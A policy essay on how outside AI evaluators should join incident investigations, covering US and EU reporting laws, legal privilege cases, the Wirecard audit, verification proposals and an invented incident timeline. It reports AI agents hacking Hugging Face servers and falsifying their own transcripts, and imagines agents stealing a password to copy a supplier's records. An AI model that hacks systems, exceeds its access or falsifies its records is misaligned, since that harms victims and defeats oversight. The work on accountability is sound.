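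Any national body would also have to settle who investigates when an incident crosses borders. Annex 13 assigns the investigation to the country where an aircraft crashes. But an AI agent running in California can break into servers in several countries within an hour, and its developer holds nearly all the evidence about why it did so. It would make more sense for the developer's country to lead and for the affected countries to send representatives, as the country where the aircraft was made does in aviation.

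### Investigator, party or witness

An evaluator's role in such a system would depend on what it did before the incident. Irregular would be a party to an investigation of Anthropic's incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute would be a party to an inquiry into its own test, because each supplied the test environment.

METR's position in the Hugging Face case is less clear. Its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol did not contribute to the attack the way a faulty part contributes to a crash, so METR might not qualify as a party. The METR staff who wrote the assessment would be witnesses, and so would an embedded assessor who first noticed an attack or helped stop it.

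An evaluator with no earlier role could join the investigators. The NTSB excludes nearly all outside consultants, which would be a mistake in AI because developers employ so many of the experts. RAND's proposal to make independent specialists full members of the team fits better. The NTSB already has a suitable model in its work abroad, where it can appoint technical advisers who follow its directions and secrecy rules. METR or Apollo Research could work for a public AI investigator on those terms. The investigator would choose the people, obtain the evidence and decide what to publish.

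## What reporting laws and legal secrecy do to the evaluator's role

No public AI investigator exists yet, so an evaluator who joins an incident response works under a contract with the developer, often alongside its lawyers. The evaluator learns things an ordinary test would not reveal, such as which security holes are still open, which customers lost data, who ignored an alert, and what the company expects its victims to claim. Some of this should stay secret for a while, because publishing an unpatched security hole helps attackers.

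The evaluator also takes on obligations. The developer can sue it for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If a lawsuit follows the incident, the evaluator may have to keep its notes and hand them over to the other side. If the developer's law firm hired the evaluator, the lawyers will expect to control whatever it writes.

These obligations are most awkward when an evaluator learns in confidence that something it published earlier was wrong. Suppose METR had found out, while working at OpenAI in August, that the company had withheld important incidents from it before its June assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still be relying on that assessment, but METR could not fully correct it without revealing what it had learned. For US financial auditors, auditing standard AS 2905 covers this situation. An auditor who discovers that a published opinion rested on wrong facts must ask the client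 to tell investors. If the client refuses, the auditor warns regulators, and anyone it knows to be relying on the opinion, to stop relying on it. If the client has blocked the auditor's inquiries, the warning can leave out the details. AI evaluators have no such rule to follow or to cite when a developer objects.

### Four reporting schemes

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, covers developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", and four kinds of event qualify:

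- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
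- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four triggers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the shorter deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

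One of the EU's two incident-reporting schemes, Article 73 of the AI Act, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 defines causation broadly, so a system that misreads a scan has caused a serious incident if a doctor relies on the reading and the patient is harmed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases until December 2027, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before then.

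The second EU scheme covers general-purpose models like those OpenAI and Anthropic build. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for those reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 73 (EU AI Act) | EU code of practice |
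|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four events above | The same four events | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, where the model played a part |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer knows or has reason to believe that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
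| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
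| Outside evaluators | No role in the developer's report; may report as members of the public | No role in the developer's report; may report as members of the public | No role | May send information to the developer or the AI Office |

Whether an incident must be reported depends on the law's triggers, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought the narrower law was a mistake. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception trigger is more arguable. METR found agents falsifying their own transcripts, and although this happened during a test, OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. But somebody would still have to show that the falsifications, all of them small trials, demonstrated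 a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about that for months, which is a problem when the rule sets a 15-day deadline. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after the attack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

The EU code fits the attack much better because it names cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July, assuming the code covers an unreleased research model. The deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these dates.

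Deadlines would have mattered more for the warnings OpenAI's staff had in May and June. None of the four schemes clearly requires a developer to report near misses like these when they happen. The code comes closest, since a developer's report of a serious incident under it should also describe related near misses.

The code also calls for the most detail afterwards. Developers must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports should include a root-cause analysis, which outside evaluators are good at. California requires the date, a short plain statement, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. New York starts from the same short form, but the New York State Senate's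 *S. 8828* lets the new office consider requiring more information after an incident. The office could use that power to ask for a root-cause report and whether anyone outside the company had checked it.

Any evaluator should welcome the rule in Article 73 that a provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident. The American laws have no equivalent, but they do require a developer that redacts its published safety framework or transparency report to describe and justify the redaction and to keep the full text for five years. This requirement does not cover an evaluator's report, so METR has had to negotiate for something similar in its contracts.

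A common format would make reports from these schemes easier to compare. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published one in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the model and its task. Governments and incident databases can adopt the format, but it doesn't require anyone to report anything.

### When the evaluator knows and the authorities don't

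None of the four schemes requires an outside evaluator to report an incident. A listed company's auditor must report a serious illegal act to the SEC if the board ignores it, but an AI evaluator that finds an unreported incident has no such duty unless its contract creates one.

SB 53 leaves a gap when an incident happens in the evaluator's own laboratory. The law requires a developer to report any critical safety incident involving its models, wherever it occurs. If a Claude model did something reportable in a test Irregular was running, Anthropic would have to report it, but only after discovering it. Irregular would have no duty under SB 53 even to tell Anthropic. Their contract could easily close this gap by requiring Irregular to notify Anthropic within a day.

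An evaluator's findings can also start the developer's reporting period. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin once a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A memo from an embedded assessor headed "possible loss of control" might be enough. That makes the assessor more useful to the public, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to want such memos to be vague, or the assessor to call before writing one.

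California and New York both let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and nothing in either law excludes evaluators. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. A sensible agency would give a short report from METR more attention than most.

A nondisclosure agreement can deter an evaluator from reporting. It usually covers everything the developer has not made public, and an evaluator that broke it could be sued for damages and lose its access. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals, including employees and contractors, immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not expressly protect them from claims for breach of contract, but American courts are often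 reluctant to enforce a promise to hide illegal conduct from the authorities.

SB 53's whistleblower section gives evaluators very little protection. It bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and from making contracts that prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits the work of METR's embedded team fairly well, but the team's members are not Anthropic's employees. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* confirms that evaluation providers are not protected from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation, and notes that developers commonly hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Late amendments had narrowed who could claim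 protection, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It would probably bar METR from punishing one of its researchers for reporting a developer's violation to the authorities. But the developer, not METR, is the one with a reason to retaliate. OpenAI or Anthropic could let the evaluator's contract lapse, and an employment law does not protect an organisation that loses its access.

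The narrow trigger for reporting weakens these protections for outsiders as well as the duty on developers, because the general law and the trade secrets immunity both protect reports of legal violations. If the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, a developer that kept quiet about it would not have broken SB 53's reporting rule, and an evaluator who reported it would have to identify some other violation. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that merely said nothing would not have broken that ban either.

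Other whistleblower laws are broader. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and applies to dangers to public health or safety even where nobody has broken a law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an individual consultant in New York would have to rely on that general law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. It protects self-employed people and anyone working for a contractor or supplier, and no contract can waive its protections. It also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Californian law does not explicitly protect public disclosure in any circumstances. However, a researcher in Berkeley working under a contract governed by Californian law would find it hard to rely on the European rules.

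None of the four schemes requires a developer to tell the victim. Hugging Face noticed its own intrusion, but a smaller company might not, and the evaluator reading the transcripts could be the first person outside the developer to learn of the hack. Laws on personal data sometimes require notice, and a developer would usually give it anyway. If it didn't, the evaluator would have to choose between keeping its promise of confidentiality to the developer and giving the victim a warning it urgently needed.

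### Capital One and the report written for lawyers

A developer can also keep an incident report secret by having its lawyers commission it. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its advisers prepare because they expect litigation. Both can extend to technical experts who help the lawyers, and an expert cannot waive the client's protection.

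Litigation over a 2019 data breach at Capital One, an American bank, showed a limit of this protection. A hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Capital One already had an agreement with the security company Mandiant, dating from 2015, and in January 2019 it had signed a new order for up to 285 hours of help with incidents, which it paid for as a "business critical" expense.

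Capital One confirmed the breach on 19 July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On 24 July the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a further agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work on the same payment terms, but would take direction from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. Mandiant finished the report in September. The lawyers passed it to the bank's legal department and board, and copies eventually went to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountants.

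Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020, Magistrate Judge John Anderson ordered the bank to hand it over, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June. To withhold the report, Capital One had to show that Mandiant would not have written a substantially similar one if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and it could not. Adding a law firm to the contract was not enough, because the bank had hired Mandiant for this kind of work long before the breach, the new agreement barely changed the task, and many people had used the report for ordinary business. The order gave the report to the customers' lawyers but did not make it public.

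Other companies have kept their reports privileged by running two inquiries. After thieves stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013, one Verizon team investigated for the card companies and another helped Target's lawyers. In 2015 a court in Minnesota largely upheld the privilege over the lawyers' inquiry, partly because Target had handed over the findings of the other one. The law firm Clark Hill made a similar argument after its own breach and lost in 2021. The judge found little sign that a second inquiry had taken place, and noted that the firm had shared the report it said was for legal advice with its IT staff and the FBI.

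These rulings give a company a reason to make its legal report less useful to everyone else. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people who respond to cyber incidents, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations, or to write no report at all, and sometimes kept the findings from the client's own security staff. This was understandable, because a recommendation to add monitoring suggests that the company should have had it already, and each extra reader makes it harder to argue that the report was written for legal advice.

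A report meant for the public would require the opposite of almost all these choices. A full public report on the Hugging Face attack would cover who at OpenAI knew what in May and June, and what the company should change. A defence lawyer would expect both to help the other side. An evaluator can't satisfy both the public and the lawyers with one document. If it tries, the lawyers are likely to get their way, since they work for the company that controls the evidence.

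OpenAI's arrangement last summer was a little like Target's, since CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers while METR published separately. The separation was less clear, though, because CrowdStrike also did work that any company would want after such an attack, even without a lawsuit. Under the Capital One test, that could make CrowdStrike's written work hard to protect from disclosure. OpenAI also relied publicly on CrowdStrike's checking, which would give a litigant another argument for seeing the written work.

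OpenAI did not hire METR through its lawyers, so someone suing OpenAI could ask a court for METR's notes and its private report to OpenAI, which quoted far more of the agents' reasoning than the public version did. The risk of disclosure makes it harder for a developer to hide what an evaluator found, but it also gives the developer a reason to show evaluators less next time or to insist that they work for its lawyers. An evaluator that works for the developer's lawyers may do useful work, but it should not call its report independent.

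### Parliament asks for METR's report

The public can't see the parts of METR's November assessment that Anthropic redacted. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, tested whether elected representatives can see them by asking Anthropic for the full text.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and said of the redactions, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

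Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same subject line, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

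Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated worry is that rivals would learn from the material, but a rival learns nothing from a document that MPs read in a locked room. White did not explain why a confidential reading would be unsafe. One possible reason is that a company may doubt that a committee can bind itself to secrecy, given what happened to Facebook. In November 2018 another Commons committee made an American businessman, Ted Kramer, hand over internal Facebook documents while he was visiting London. A Californian court had sealed them, but the committee published them the following month, protected from legal action by parliamentary privilege. Byrne's committee would therefore do well to offer firm terms, such as a reading room and no copies.

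The Kramer case also matters for evaluators because Kramer did not work for Facebook. His company had obtained the documents through its lawsuit against Facebook. METR knows what Anthropic removed, and a committee that failed to get the report from Anthropic could ask METR for it. METR could decline from California, but a METR researcher who happened to be in London with the report on a laptop might find it much harder to refuse. The researcher would then have conflicting obligations to a British committee and under an American contract. Evaluators could avoid this by agreeing with developers, before work begins, how to respond to a demand from a legislature or a court.

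This dispute concerns an ordinary assessment in which nobody had been harmed. After an incident, the developer would have all of Anthropic's reasons for refusing and would also have to consider lawsuits.

### Candour and concealment

Defenders of confidential reporting usually argue that people admit more when the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The best evidence comes from aviation. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report safety problems in return for limited immunity, but many didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details and publishes the rest in a searchable database. The system has received more than two million reports.

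AI developers have shown some of the same candour in private. OpenAI, for example, told METR about its internal incidents in June. The drafters of SB 53 had another reason for secrecy: publishing an incident report could threaten public safety or compromise the response.

NASA's system, unlike the American AI laws, is for near misses and minor violations. Its protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the NTSB investigates aviation accidents and publishes the results. California and New York do nearly the opposite, requiring reports only of the most serious events and keeping those reports from the public. Their laws almost entirely leave out near misses, where a promise of secrecy would do most to encourage reporting.

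The yearly summaries won't make up for this. Both states must anonymise and aggregate the incidents they publish, which protects identities among thousands of pilots but hardly at all among so few frontier AI developers. In January 2026, LawAI could name only two that were publicly known, OpenAI and xAI. Even if there are now ten, a summary detailed enough to be useful to other developers would identify the company. The agency can choose to send the reports themselves further up, to the legislature and the governor in California, but CalMatters (2025) reported that even those copies might leave out companies' trade secrets.

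Last summer's events also suggest that companies will admit a good deal without a promise of secrecy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each published their own failures within about a week of discovering them. Both did so after OpenAI's announcement had made the subject impossible to avoid, so they may have been more open than they would have been without it. Publication also let outsiders question Anthropic's first, generous explanation of its model's behaviour. Few people could have objected if Anthropic had only filed that explanation confidentially with the state of California.

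Secrecy is easier to justify for some material than for the rest. Engineers will speak more freely if their interviews stay private, and details of a security hole should stay private until it is fixed. Neither reason applies to the basic facts of a serious incident, such as which model was involved, what it did, whom it harmed and when the developer first knew. Developers will most want to withhold when they first knew, and an evaluator who joins the response will often have that information.

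## Ways to divide the work

An evaluator that helps with an incident will usually have some conflict of interest, but the developer may still need its help. Seven arrangements can limit the harm from this conflict. Most need only a contract, though a public investigator would need a law.

| Arrangement | Threat it reduces | What it leaves | Speed | Money | Scarce staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
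| Disclosure alone | None directly; it warns readers | Every threat | No delay | Almost none | None |
| Separate teams in one organisation | Personal self-review and familiarity | The organisation's interest in its reputation and access | Hours, if planned | Some duplicated work | Up to twice as many people |
| A second organisation for the inquiry | Self-review | Dependence on the developer for evidence | Days or weeks, less with a retainer | A second contract | Another expert team |
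| Cooling-off period before certifying | Familiarity and advocacy; some self-review | Dependence on access and fees | Delays the certificate unless someone else can test | Little | Rules out those who know most |
| Pooled funding and assignment by a third party | Self-interest from fees and from being chosen | Self-review; dependence on access | Slow to set up, quick with a rota | A levy or public money | A few administrators |
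| Guaranteed publication rights | Secrecy and omission | Softened wording; evidence the developer never shared | A short wait for redactions | Legal fees | None |
| Public investigator with evaluators as experts | Dependence on the developer for scope, evidence and publication | Self-review by experts who assessed the model | Years to create, quick afterwards | A public budget | Competes for the same people |

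Disclosure takes little effort and can be combined with all the other options. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes in *Frontier AI Auditing*. These would be more useful than a note in each report, because journalists and rivals could look for ties that an evaluator had forgotten to mention.

Of the arrangements that change who does the work, separate teams for auditing and incident response are the quickest to set up. They also need separate directors, because dividing the staff achieves little if the person who approved the earlier assessment also approves the incident report. Small organisations would struggle with this. Brundage and colleagues estimate that Apollo Research has roughly 15 to 20 staff, and that all the specialised evaluators, including government institutes, have a few hundred in total.

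A fixed cooling-off period makes sense for people who change employers, but less sense for an evaluator that wants to rate a repair. An evaluator that waited a year to rate a monitor it had advised on might find that the developer had already scrapped the monitor. It would be better for the evaluator to wait until the developer has replaced the monitor or another organisation has rated it.

Pooled funding would change little for METR, which already refuses developers' fees, but it would matter more for commercial firms such as Irregular. Assignment by a third party would affect both, and the Gujarat trial gives some reason to think it would help. It could also save time after an incident, because the developer would already have an investigator and could not spend the first week looking for a sympathetic one. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to developer payment by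 the end of 2026, but they found too little evidence to recommend a particular model.

### What KPMG could not verify at Wirecard

The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, is a good test of how much a second organisation can achieve. Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from business that outside partners handled for it. The *Financial Times* published evidence that some of the customers and revenue were fictitious. The accounting firm EY had approved the accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018. In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees its managers, hired EY's rival KPMG to investigate.

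KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes better working terms than most AI evaluators have. KPMG chose its own methods, worked for almost six months and interviewed Wirecard's partners in Dubai and the Philippines. But for 2016 to 2018, it received none of the evidence it needed: transaction data, the partners' contracts with merchants, and bank statements and confirmations for the trust accounts that supposedly held the money. The partners held the older data and had not cooperated. Wirecard did supply transactions for December 2019 from a new system, but KPMG warned that they proved nothing about the earlier years.

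On the allegations about Singapore, KPMG first reviewed what EY and other advisers had done, and did its own work only where it thought this necessary. A second organisation that relies on the first one's work can easily repeat its mistakes.

Wirecard received KPMG's report in the early hours of 28 April 2020 and issued a statement about it before eight that morning. The statement, *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020), told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of false accounts. But KPMG had written that it could not adequately trace the disputed transactions, as the NZ Herald reported in *KPMG unable to verify Wirecard's third-party profits*. The journalist Geoffrey Smith added that KPMG had asked Wirecard's managers to declare that they had handed over everything, and that they never made the declaration.

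Wirecard replied in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that the evidence verified the revenues to the standard of an annual audit. It cited confirmations of the balances from the partners and trustees, but KPMG had wanted confirmations from the banks. On 22 June, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in trust accounts was missing, according to ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

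Hiring KPMG dealt with the self-review threat, but Wirecard and its partners still controlled the evidence. Although KPMG never proved the fraud, it told readers exactly which records it lacked. That was easier to defend for a firm that had not previously approved the accounts. EY also deserves some credit for eventually reaching the right answer when it refused to approve the 2019 accounts in June 2020, even though it had its earlier approvals to defend.

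An AI developer could repeat Wirecard's announcement almost word for word after an inquiry in which the investigators saw only the transcripts the developer chose to supply. To prevent this, the contract could bar the developer from describing the findings before the report is public, and require the investigator to list every record it requested but didn't receive. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

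### What the main proposals provide after an incident

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out eight principles for auditing the most advanced AI developers. Audits should cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, state how much assurance they give, use deep access, keep up with changes, be done by independent experts, follow rigorous methods and report results clearly. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many co-authors, so some of the people proposing these principles work for organisations that would have to follow them.

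Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a review of whether the developer's controls were in place and its risk decisions were appropriate. It would have covered OpenAI's decision in June to let the ExploitGym run continue, which was outside METR's August remit. The paper also calls for a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, but its sections on independence and continuous assurance don't explain on which side helping with a response would fall. By the accountants' logic, explaining the incident would be close to auditing, while designing the repair would be consulting.

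The paper also warns auditors against depending heavily on one client. Other professions typically cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, though Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these limits may be too low for a field with so few clients. The fees from a long incident response could push a small evaluator past either limit in a single year.

Another group of proposals relies on independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the basic model, in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public learned of the July incidents only because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose them. They are right about this, though Freedman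 runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs. They don't address who should investigate when a model fails after an IVO has approved it.

The most detailed version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO and give it unredacted records. The IVO would report at least every six months. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but in September the bill was still in House committees.

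The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Developers would have 72 hours to report. But the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on incident reporting and AI auditing, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), so the states would lose influence.

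After an incident, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment. An IVO that concluded its earlier approval no longer held would have seven days to tell the government and the developer at the same time. METR now lacks this sort of procedure. The Under Secretary could also review redactions that federal or participating state officials thought too broad, so the developer would no longer make the final decision on them.

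The bill does much less to separate advice from certification. The IVO would recommend corrective actions, and the developer would describe its response. The IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate, even if the developer had promised repairs but not yet made them. A developer that accepted every recommendation could expect a favourable opinion, because an unfavourable one would imply that the IVO's own recommendations were wrong.

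The licensing rule could make this worse. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful before an incident, although it might also encourage them to protect themselves with very long lists of recommendations. But after an incident, an IVO that admitted missing the cause would be providing evidence for revoking its own licence. The Under Secretary could avoid the problem by ordering the extra assessment from a different IVO, which the bill seems to allow but doesn't require.

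Other provisions of the bill would make honesty easier. It protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, and Fathom has said that unclear liability is one reason evaluators stay out of the market. The bill also requires a separate annual audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety framework. If a different organisation did that audit, it would already know the company when an incident happened and could take over the inquiry quickly.

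AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI republished, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their independent verification organizations. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. The article does not mention incident response when it introduces the proposal. A related post by the Institute for Law & AI draws an analogy with fire insurance, in which a company that insures a whole neighbourhood gains more from each fire-resistant house than the homeowner does. An insurer covering several AI developers would similarly want all of them to learn from one developer's incident.

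Insurers' incentives are less reassuring after an incident. An insurer might want the investigator to find a cause that the policy excludes, or it might be paying for the developer's defence and prefer a report with few admissions. It would also have no financial stake in damage above the policy's limit, which a catastrophe could easily exceed. An insurer that chose the auditor before an incident should therefore not choose the investigator afterwards.

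CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* raises a more basic problem, that insurers can't see whether their customers really have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to check this. Freedman and Hadfield think IVOs could supply the missing information, so insurance may depend on independent verification more than it can replace it.

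### An invented incident, from the first hour to the sixth month

Suppose a developer called Marlow uses a coding agent on its own systems. In March, an evaluator called Tern published an opinion that the safeguards were adequate, and two of Tern's staff now work inside Marlow. In September, several dozen copies of the agent use a stolen password to enter a supplier's network and copy its customer records. Another evaluator, Heron, has never assessed Marlow but is on retainer for emergencies at a fee that doesn't depend on its findings. Marlow's board has a safety committee with no executives on it.

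| Time | What has to happen | Tern's permitted role | Who does the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | End the runs and disable the password | Advise | Marlow's on-call manager decides and acts |
| First day | Preserve the records; warn the supplier | Advise on what to copy | Marlow copies everything, gives Heron a set and warns the supplier |
| First week | Set the inquiry's scope; notify authorities; correct earlier assurances | Certify only that nobody should still rely on its March opinion | The board committee agrees the scope with Heron; Marlow notifies the authorities |
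| First month | Establish what the agents did | Observe: search transcripts under Heron's direction | Heron checks samples against the originals and publishes the facts |
| Months 2 and 3 | Find out why it happened and who missed the signs | Observe: give evidence and a signed theory | Heron judges the causes, including any failure by Tern |
| Month 4 | Change training, permissions and monitoring | Advise on what the repair must achieve | Marlow's engineers design and build it |
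| Months 5 and 6 | Test the repair | Observe: repeat the September attack and report the result | A security firm designs new attacks; Heron certifies the result |

The plan gives Tern no power to decide, but it may need an exception for the first hour. If nobody at Marlow answers the phone, Tern's staff should be able to end the runs under instructions Marlow wrote in advance. Heron can review that decision later.

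Tern has to withdraw its March opinion itself, because outsiders have no other way to know that Tern no longer supports it. A one-sentence notice is enough, and it needn't reveal anything confidential. If Tern waited for Heron's findings, Marlow's customers would rely for months on an opinion that Tern already doubts.

Letting Tern search the transcripts saves time because its staff already know how Marlow stores them. But Tern could miss material that would embarrass it, even by accident. Heron should draw its own random sample and check how much of that sample Tern's searches found, much as METR did with the message board at OpenAI.

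By the sixth month, Heron has a conflict of its own. It has worked with Marlow's engineers since September, and if its diagnosis in month 3 was wrong, it would test for the wrong things in month 5. A security firm therefore designs the new attacks. Heron will also have published an opinion on Marlow's monitoring, so a second incident the following year would need a third evaluator. Because the field is so small, a developer with frequent incidents could run out of independent investigators.

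The extra staff time looks manageable. Suppose three people at Tern could have done everything without Heron in twelve weeks, or 36 person-weeks. Heron's three investigators might each need three extra weeks to learn Marlow's systems. The handovers might add two person-weeks and the new attacks another four. The total would be 51 person-weeks, about 40% more. Five such incidents a year would occupy five or six people full-time.

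A few hundred evaluators could probably spare them, although only some have the right skills. Staffing several incidents at once would be harder. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all had incidents to explain within a few weeks of one another.

### If only Tern has the expertise

Suppose Heron doesn't exist, and only Tern can interpret the agent's transcripts. This is plausible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) noted that few outside organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments. Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator was "nearly impossible" in such an undeveloped field.

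| Arrangement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes, and readers need it more |
| Separate teams | Yes, if Tern can staff the inquiry without anyone who worked on the March opinion |
| A second organisation | Only for questions that don't need Tern's expertise |
| Cooling-off period | Only if Marlow can wait for a certificate |
| Pooled funding and assignment | Pooled funding does; assignment is pointless with one candidate |
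| Publication rights | Yes |
| Public investigator | Yes, with Tern's staff working under its direction |

Much of the inquiry doesn't need Tern's expertise. A law firm or a security company could find out who received the first alert and why the runs continued. It could also check whether Tern's March opinion claimed more than the evidence in Tern's files supported. That firm could lead the inquiry and sign the report, with Tern as a subcontractor for the transcripts.

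Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that people who have recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor that doesn't have that conflict. They admit that the lead could become a front for a subcontractor that does all the real work. Readers could better judge whether this had happened if the lead published where it had challenged Tern and what Tern did in response.

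The FRONTIER Act might rule out this solution. It holds subcontractors to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO that hires them, and leaves the details to later regulations. If those regulations treated Tern's March opinion as a disqualifying conflict, the lead could not hire the only people able to read the transcripts. A narrow exemption would be sensible, provided the lead disclosed it and kept Tern out of any judgement about its own earlier work.

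Tern can also make its work easier to check later. It can publish its test plan and pass mark before Marlow begins the repair, and record its methods in enough detail for another organisation to repeat them. Marlow would have to keep the transcripts and the relevant checkpoints.

That leaves the certificate in month 6, which nobody independent can issue. Tern can publish all its test results without vouching for the repair, even if Marlow reasonably argues that an opinion from the organisation that knows the system best would be better than nothing. Financial auditors similarly disclaim an opinion when they can't get enough evidence. Marlow could then keep its agents off the internet until another organisation could test them, or lift the restriction and tell its customers that no independent organisation had approved the repair.
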